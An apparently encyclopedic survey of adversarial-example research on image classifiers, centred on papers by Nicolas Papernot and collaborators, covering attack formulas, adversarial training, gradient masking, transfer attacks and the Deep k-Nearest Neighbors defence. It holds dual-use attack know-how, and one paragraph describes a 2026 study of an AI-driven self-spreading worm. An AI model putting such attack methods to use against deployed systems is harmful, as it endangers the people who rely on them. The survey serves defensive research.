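# Adversarial robustness and invariance in the work of Nicolas Papernot, the CleverHans Lab and collaborators

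## Adversarial examples and how defences were judged in 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. Most research concerns images. An attacker makes changes too faint for a person to notice, and a model that recognised the original image mislabels the altered one. Between 2017 and 2020 Nicolas Papernot, who works on the security of machine learning, published four papers on the problem with co-authors. Two propose defences, Ensemble Adversarial Training and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. The other two argue that the usual measure of a defence, whether predictions stay constant under small changes, can itself produce errors. Most of the vocabulary and tests used in the four papers existed by the end of 2017.

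### How a small change alters a prediction

An image classifier is a function that maps an image to a list of probabilities, one for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled from 0 to 1. In a neural network, this function consists of many layers of simple arithmetic controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

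To train a network, developers feed it images whose labels they know and measure its error with a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and adjust all the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the image's pixels instead, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

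*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple classifier to show why tiny changes to pixels can matter. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. If they add ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative weight, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the total rises by 0.1 for an image of 100 pixels and by 100 for an image of 100,000. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the changes it makes to the total mostly cancel out.

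Deep networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs come close because near-linear networks are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that an attack that assumes linearity also worked on deep networks. In their best-known demonstration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel is changed by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

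### Norms, bounds and datasets

To compare attacks and defences, researchers need to measure how large a change is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures in common use. Each is a norm, which turns a list of differences into a single size. For example, a grey image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), might be changed to (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9). The differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

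- The l-0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The l-2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4². Here it is 0.5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Here it is 0.4.

The choice of norm matters more in a larger image. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.3 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.3, an l-2 distance of 8.4 and an l-0 distance of 784. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under all three. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 may make the first change but not the second, while an attacker who may alter only ten pixels can make the second but not the first. The tester fixes the limit, called the norm bound and written ε, in advance. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three norms perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

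Papers in this literature often use three public datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is by far the hardest of the three to defend. Testers commonly allowed an l-infinity change of 0.3 on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white and the digit stays legible, and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

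### Single-step attacks, iterative attacks and adversarial training

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the weights and L the loss. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and sign keeps only whether each component is positive or negative, so each pixel moves up or down by exactly ε. The attack takes one gradient calculation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

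FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction that the gradient gives at the starting point. Where the loss curves, the step can miss. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π denotes projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point within the bound and, on MNIST, took 40 steps of size 0.01.

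Adversarial training turns these attacks into a defence, by training the model on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on FGSM images, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a more general form:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

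The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change δ within the bound that raises the loss on each image the most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers this worst loss instead of the loss on the unaltered image. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights using the altered images.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the method's value depends on how close PGD gets to it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The result is good evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. FGSM was a poor substitute for PGD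 in training, because networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε overfitted to them and showed no robustness to PGD.

The method takes considerable computation because each weight update requires a full run of the attack first, which adds 40 gradient calculations on MNIST and seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Attempts to apply the method to ImageNet had not succeeded by 2017, and researchers working at that scale used single-step attacks instead.

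### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute all these gradients directly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines the white-box attacker as also having the training algorithm, the architecture, the training data and the random numbers from the training run. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but often does not need them, because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network will often fool another with a different design and different training data. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains their own model, crafts adversarial examples on it with white-box methods, and applies them to the target.

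Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works against commercial services even when the attacker has almost no data. They began with a handful of images, queried the target for labels, and trained a substitute model on them. They then shifted each image in the direction in which the substitute's output changed most, queried the target for new labels, and retrained the substitute, repeating these steps for several rounds. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they crafted on the substitute. Digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, after only 800 queries to each and with pixel changes of 0.3.

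The same experiments exposed a weakness in how researchers tested defences. Some defences leave a model with gradients that no longer point towards harmful changes to the input, although such changes still exist. Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, and the model looks robust. A substitute model has no such defence, so its gradients still lead to harmful changes, and those changes transfer to the defended model.

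One of their examples was Papernot's own earlier defence, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. This flattens the loss around the training images and leaves FGSM with little gradient to follow. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network, but succeeded with adversarial examples crafted on a substitute network. Distillation had cut the success rate of published attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new white-box attacks needed no substitute and succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time.

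Adversarial training was also vulnerable to transfer attacks. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Examples crafted on the network itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples crafted on a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the lower white-box rate means that the white-box attack was not working properly. When the training examples also had ε = 0.3, both rates fell to around 1%. Papernot and co-authors concluded more generally in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) that a defence will fail against a transfer attack if it only hinders the search for adversarial examples and leaves the model's underlying mistakes in place.

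Many researchers went on proposing such defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted for 2018 and whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that any tester can check:

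- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none
- a larger norm bound does not raise the attacker's success rate
- an attack with no bound at all still fails on some images.

PGD-based adversarial training showed none of them. The attacks left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence at 47% accuracy, close to what its designers had reported.

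### Robust accuracy and proof

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under every change the attack tries within the norm bound. Mądry and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy they found for each kind of PGD attack, and these results give an idea of the state of the art in 2017.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε ≈ 0.03 |
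|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

These figures depend on the attacker's effort. PGD with 40 steps and one starting point reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 93.2%. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, it reduced the same network's accuracy to 89.3% at the same ε. A better attack can only lower the number, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

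A certified defence comes with a proof that predictions stay constant within a stated norm bound. This gives a lower limit on robustness that no later attack can overturn. Such proofs are hard to obtain. Tramèr and colleagues knew of three certified defences, all for small changes to MNIST images, and comparable guarantees for ImageNet seemed to them out of reach.

Robust accuracy and certificates both assume that the original label remains correct for every image within the bound. This assumption fails for large bounds. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The reported accuracy was high because the defence was tested only with FGSM, a weak attack, and not because the model was robust. Papernot's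 two later papers on invariance examine the same assumption at bounds that researchers considered reasonable.

### The authors and the CleverHans Lab

Papernot wrote the two defence papers at Pennsylvania State University, partly while at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and gave Google Brain as his affiliation on the two invariance papers. Florian Tramèr of Stanford University led the work on Ensemble Adversarial Training and on the 2020 invariance paper, and Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen led the 2019 invariance paper. Papernot joined the University of Toronto in autumn 2019, according to the university's *Q&A — Meet Professor Nicolas Papernot* (2019), so his group there, the CleverHans Lab, is newer than three of the four papers. It is also newer than the CleverHans software library, which provides standard attack code so that researchers can test different defences against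 the same attacks. Ian Goodfellow, Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley maintained version 1.0.0 from OpenAI and Penn State. The name refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The lab has since taken over the library, though Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted no changes to the code in the latest year it covered.

The CleverHans Lab's *Our mission* says the group aims to advance the security and privacy of machine learning, and altered images are now a small part of that work. The Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot* lists recent projects that include methods for making a model forget particular training data and for auditing models cryptographically. Papernot's 2025 papers cover topics including classifiers that decline to answer when unsure and the removal of sensitive details from prompts. In June 2026 the lab released a study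 of a different kind of attack. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading program that uses freely available AI models to choose how to attack each machine. They ran it on a simulated network of dozens of devices, closed off from the internet, as the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* describes. The program used the computing power of the machines it captured to attack the next ones.

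## 2017 to 2018: Training on attacks borrowed from other models

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on a mixture of unaltered images and single-step adversarial examples, and concluded that the network had some protection against attackers who lacked its weights. The discovery that this protection was much weaker than it looked led to Ensemble Adversarial Training.

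Their attack was a variant of FGSM, here called Step-LL, that moves the image towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

They avoided plain FGSM because it uses the true label to compute its change, and a network trained on FGSM images learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the change. That network classified 87.0% of new FGSM images correctly at ε = 16/255, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. It disappeared with Step-LL, which does not use the true label.

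Training on Step-LL images raised a network's accuracy on such images from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16/255. Against an iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. However, the iterative examples transferred poorly. Only 9% to 15% of those that fooled one undefended network also fooled another, compared with 47% to 59% of single-step FGSM examples. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to use single-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

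### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr and colleagues showed why that resistance was misleading. Single-step training replaces the worst loss within the norm bound with the loss on the one image that the attack produces:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

Training can bring this quantity close to zero in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no image within the bound has a high loss. Or the loss may stay high elsewhere within the bound while the attack stops finding the places where it is high:

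L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The second outcome is possible because the attack computes its gradient from the network's own weights, which training changes. If the loss bends sharply very close to each image, the gradient there points in a poor direction for the attack, and the resulting images are easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum and distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, in which a network would learn to handle the particular images it had seen. Examples crafted on the adversarially trained networks were weak even against undefended networks, so training had made the attack itself less effective.

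They measured the damage on 1,000 test images, using an iterative attack to estimate the highest loss within the bound. The single-step attack reached 19% of that loss on an undefended Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. (The paper's wording is "within 19%", but the fall to 7% indicates a weaker attack only if the figures are shares of the maximum.) The directions in which the single-step and iterative attacks moved the image also became less similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

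The error rates pointed the same way. With ε = 16/256, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under the white-box single-step attack and 36.3% when the attacker computed the same attack on another network. To get past the bend in the loss, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that first takes a small random step. They call it R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y))

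N(0, I) supplies an independent random number for each pixel, so the first line moves every pixel up or down by α at random. The second line spends the rest of the allowance on an ordinary FGSM step from the new position. The attack still needs only one gradient calculation. The ImageNet tests used the least-likely-class version, with α set to half of ε, and gave these error rates:

| Network | Single step | Random step, then single step | Two gradient steps |
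|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained Inception v3 worked better when the first step was random than when it was computed, because the model's gradients close to the image were less useful to the attacker than a random direction. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, a random first step also strengthened the single-step attack, but two computed steps worked better.

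As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues tried training on R+FGSM instead. Their MNIST model was more than 90% accurate on R+FGSM images, but only 18.0% accurate under PGD with 20 steps.

### Attacks from networks that do not change

Their own remedy was to take the attack partly out of the trained network's control. Ensemble Adversarial Training works as follows:

1. The trainer collects several networks that have already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way, and fixes their weights.
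2. For each batch of images, the trainer picks a source at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
3. The trainer computes Step-LL examples on the source and substitutes them for half of the images in the batch.
4. The trainer updates the weights of the network in training on the mixed batch.

Training cannot weaken an attack computed on a fixed network, because that network's weights do not change. The network in training can lower its loss on those images only by classifying them correctly. Since adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks, the borrowed images also approximate the worst case in the inner maximization reasonably well. Bending the loss surface still lowers the loss on batches whose attacks are computed on the network in training, which are about a third of the total with two fixed networks and a quarter with three, but not on the rest.

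The method may take little computation, because the trainer can compute the fixed networks' gradients once for the whole training set. In practice, though, Inception v3 took 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 in the 2016 work, partly because the batches were smaller.

For testing, Tramèr and colleagues set aside three networks that had played no part in training. They computed five kinds of attack on each one and on all three together, 20 attacks in total, and reported the highest error. These are the results for Inception ResNet v2, their most robust design:

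| Training | Unaltered images | White-box single-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Standard single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble Adversarial Training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, ensemble training reduced the worst transfer error by 7.5 percentage points and raised error on unaltered images by 0.4 points. Error on white-box single-step attacks also rose, as expected when fewer of the training images are generated using the network itself.

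For Inception v3, adding a third fixed network made little difference to transfer error. The worst transfer error fell from 40.8% under standard adversarial training to 34.0% with two fixed networks and 33.4% with three. The third network also raised the white-box single-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the trained network, and little from the variety of fixed networks. Results on MNIST were less consistent. With three fixed networks, the worst transfer error fell for all four designs they tried, in one case from 29.3% to 14.5% and in another by only 0.1 points. With a single fixed network, it rose for one design from 32.5% to 38.6%.

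Ensemble training reduced gradient masking but did not eliminate it. On Inception ResNet v2, the single-step attack reached 14% of the loss found by the iterative attack, compared with 8% after standard adversarial training and 17% on the undefended network. Another test counted how many mutually perpendicular changes of the same size would fool Inception v3 on each of 500 images, up to a limit of 100. After standard adversarial training with large changes, the search found none for about 80% of images, but 90 or more for most of the others. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many such changes.

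The method did not resist iterative white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found error rates similar to those of the 2016 network, which an iterative attack had reduced to 1.5% accuracy. They considered robustness to attackers who lack the model's weights a more attainable goal for ImageNet, and judged the method by that goal.

### A guarantee for similar attacks

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on data from some sources and then face data from another. Here each attack counts as a source. With high probability, the following holds for every network in the chosen family:

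loss under a future attack ≤ loss under the training attacks + disc + 2R + O(√(ln(1/δ) / N))

N is the number of training images, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the family of networks can fit random labels. R and the final term shrink as N grows, but the discrepancy, disc, does not. The discrepancy compares how often two networks in the family agree on images from a training attack with how often they agree on images from the future attack. It is the largest gap over all pairs of networks, averaged over the training attacks.

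The theorem therefore guarantees robustness to a new attack only if that attack affects networks in much the same way as the attacks used in training. It also assumes, for simplicity, that all the training images come from fixed networks. Nobody can calculate the discrepancy for a future attack, so the guarantee's practical usefulness depended on how much new transfer attacks would differ from those used in training.

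### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain provided a partial answer within months by organising a contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Independent teams submitted attacks and defences for ImageNet-style photographs, and the attack programs could not query the defences. The organisers set ε between 4/255 and 16/255 and scored each defence by its average accuracy over the images from all attacks.

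The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first of 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The photographs were deliberately easy, and the network labelled 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, which let other teams build defences on it or compute white-box attacks against it.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, reported the final round, which involved 107 defences, 156 attacks and 5,000 new images. They also calculated each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

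| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denoising network in front of four classifiers | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the ensemble-trained network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Attackers used the published weights. The winning attack, for instance, computed its images on eight networks at once, including three produced by ensemble training. The bare network's worst-case score therefore reflects its white-box weakness more than its resistance to transferred attacks.

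Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that defences built on their network had better worst-case scores than the winner. This is weak evidence for ensemble training, because the network alone had the lowest worst-case score of the four. The winner, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), also had two ensemble-trained networks among its four classifiers. The random changes to the image probably account for much of the difference.

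### Stronger transfer attacks

The team behind the winning attack described it as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They argued that iterative attacks had transferred poorly because each step follows the source network's gradient too closely, and the search ends at an image that exploits quirks of that one network. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and moves in the direction of the total:

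gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The division puts every gradient on the same scale, and μ, which Dong and colleagues set to 1, controls how much of the past total carries over. With an undefended Inception v3 as the source, the attack fooled an undefended Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the plain iterative attack. Against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, no single source network gave a success rate above 16%. They then attacked six networks together, holding out one ensemble-trained network as the target in each test. This fooled the two Inception v3 targets 37.6% and 40.3% of the time, and Inception ResNet v2 23.3% of the time. The six sources included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacks were partly built on networks with the same kind of defence as the target.

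Later attacks did not need that help. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, observed that defended networks rely on different regions of an image from undefended ones, so an attack that fits the source network's regions too closely will miss the target's. They looked for one change that would work on many slightly shifted copies of the image, which they approximated with little computation by blurring the gradient before each step. All the attacks below use the same four undefended networks as sources, with ε = 16/255. The percentages are success rates against the three ensemble-trained networks.

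| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Iterative with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

FGSM had been the strongest kind of transfer attack in Tramèr and colleagues' own tests, but here it was the weakest by a wide margin. The 2016 ImageNet work and the 2017 defence had both relied on iterative attacks transferring poorly, which turned out to be true only of the iterative attacks available at the time. The result also fits the theorem's condition, since networks trained on single-step examples had no guarantee against such different attacks.

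In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues amended their paper's abstract to acknowledge that more elaborate transfer attacks reduce their models' accuracy. They also added a section on the best attack known at the time, by Wu and colleagues (2020), which left their most robust network with 22% accuracy at ε = 16/255. They maintained that ensemble training still improved robustness to these attacks, but wrote that adversarial training with iterative attacks, which had by then succeeded on ImageNet, superseded their results in both the white-box and black-box settings.

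The three networks have since become standard targets for people who design attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), an attack computed on two undefended networks fooled the three 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% of the time. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) includes them among its 12 test networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

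The analysis of single-step training has held up better than the defence. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter found, surprisingly, that training on a randomised single-step attack, with a well-chosen step size and early stopping, gave white-box robustness comparable to PGD training. Early stopping mattered because a run could suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under iterative attacks drops to almost zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high or rises.

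In this collapse, the model seems to reach the degenerate minimum suddenly. Most proposed remedies try to keep the single-step attack effective. *SORA* (2026) credits Wong and colleagues with showing that random starts can prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) added a penalty when gradients at neighbouring points differ, which directly discourages the sharp bends that Tramèr and colleagues had found. Neither remedy solved the problem, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes the collapse as a central obstacle to low-compute adversarial training.

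Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by training a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, the same symptom that Tramèr and colleagues had measured on ImageNet. From then on the training attack did almost nothing, so the network was effectively training on unaltered images. Weak tests did not detect the problem. Under PGD with three small steps, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

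Pan also measured the training loss between the robust and collapsed networks. A running average of the recent weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan moved in a straight line from that average to the current weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, but after the collapse the same move removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. This supports the claim that the training loss barely distinguishes the two solutions. It also shows that no barrier in the loss separates them, so a network can drift from one to the other and training will not push it back.

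Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on a validation set drops sharply. On CIFAR-10, the underlying training method collapsed in half of its runs without the reset and in none with it. Networks trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks. The reset alone is not enough for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan had to combine the reset with extra loss terms that keep the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images close together.

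Other researchers have looked for the cause in what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. In this comparison, the changes made by the training attack are the trigger. That explanation resembles the label leaking of 2016, when a network learned to recognise the true label from the pattern FGSM left on the image.

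## 2018 to 2022: Defences applied when the network makes a prediction

Ensemble Adversarial Training changes how a network learns, but a defender can instead leave training unchanged and check each prediction as the network makes it. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed comparing a network's internal computations on a new image with its computations on the training images. The prediction has support if the most similar training images have the predicted label. Otherwise, the image may be adversarial, ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. The aim was to recognise such images even when the network could not classify them correctly.

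### Neighbours at every layer

Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers, its representation at that layer. Early layers pick up simple shapes and colours, and later ones combine them into objects. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the network labels it "bus". The altered pixels still resemble those of other pandas, but the final output resembles that of buses, so the representation must move from one group to the other somewhere in between. Papernot and McDaniel designed their method to detect this move:

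1. The defender trains a network in the ordinary way and stores every layer's representation of every training image.
2. For a new image x, the defender finds the k training images with the closest representations at each layer and collects their labels.
3. For each candidate class j, the defender counts the collected labels that differ from j, across all layers. This count is the nonconformity score.
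4. The defender compares the count with the scores of calibration images, which are labelled images kept out of training. A calibration image's score counts the neighbours that disagree with its true label.

If Ω_λ stands for the labels collected at layer λ, and A for the calibration scores, the formulas are:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

p_j is the share of calibration images that fit their own class no better than x fits class j. The prediction is the class with the largest p_j, and its credibility is that value. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p_j.

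For example, take a network with three layers and five neighbours at each. Of the 15 labels, 12 are "panda" and 3 are "bus", so "panda" has a score of 3 and "bus" a score of 12. If 40 of 100 calibration scores are at least 3 and 2 are at least 12, then p is 0.40 for "panda" and 0.02 for "bus". Any other class disagrees with all 15 labels, so its p is at most 0.02. The prediction is "panda", with credibility 0.40 and confidence 0.98. High confidence means that no other class fits nearly as well, while low credibility means that even the best class fits poorly. A digit classifier shown a letter could easily make a prediction with high confidence and low credibility.

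The scoring comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method. If the defender rules out every class whose p_j is below 0.05, they will wrongly rule out the true class for at most about 5% of new images, however poor the network is. This guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes. Images drawn independently from one source meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new image's score for its true class is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores, so it falls in the worst 5% about 5% of the time.

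An attacker searches for an image that fits a wrong class well and its true class badly, rather than drawing one from that source, so the image's rank is no longer random. Credibility is therefore only a heuristic score against attacks, and only experiments can show how well it works.

### Results on unfamiliar and altered images

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images for MNIST. Accuracy on ordinary digits was 99.1%, compared with 99.2% for the network alone. When given images of letters, the digit classifier had an average credibility of 6%, while the network's usual confidence measure, the probability it gives to its predicted class, averaged 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. Some test images received high credibility for a class other than their recorded label, and on inspection these images were often mislabelled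 or ambiguous.

They then tested the method on adversarial examples from MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The percentages in the table are accuracies. The basic iterative method takes a series of small FGSM steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest l-2 change that alters the prediction.

| Attack | MNIST, network alone | MNIST, with neighbours | SVHN, network alone | SVHN, with neighbours |
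|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% |

Predicting from the neighbours restored most of the labels that the Carlini-Wagner attack had changed, probably because the attack changes each input as little as possible, so most of the input's neighbours still belong to the original class. Accuracy under the basic iterative method remained low, although most of the wrong predictions had low credibility. All three attacks targeted the network without the neighbour search, so these results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about the search.

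The neighbours can also help explain a mistake. In an example from earlier research on racial bias, an ImageNet classifier had predicted "basketball" for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images in that class and found seven black and three white basketball players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours became white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white with one hand raised. They inferred that both the ball and skin colour had contributed to the error. Two crops of one photograph cannot separate these causes, but the neighbours helped identify which ones to test.

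### An attack on the neighbours

To test the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked, Papernot and McDaniel used an attack that alters the input, within the norm bound, until its first-layer representation is as close as possible to that of a similar image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that people would also see the successful images differently, either as ambiguous or as showing the digit that the model predicted. If so, part of the problem was that the norm bounds were large enough to let an attacker change the true label.

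However, the attack was weak. The basic iterative method, which ignores the neighbours, had already cut MNIST accuracy to 16.8% at the smaller bound of 0.25.

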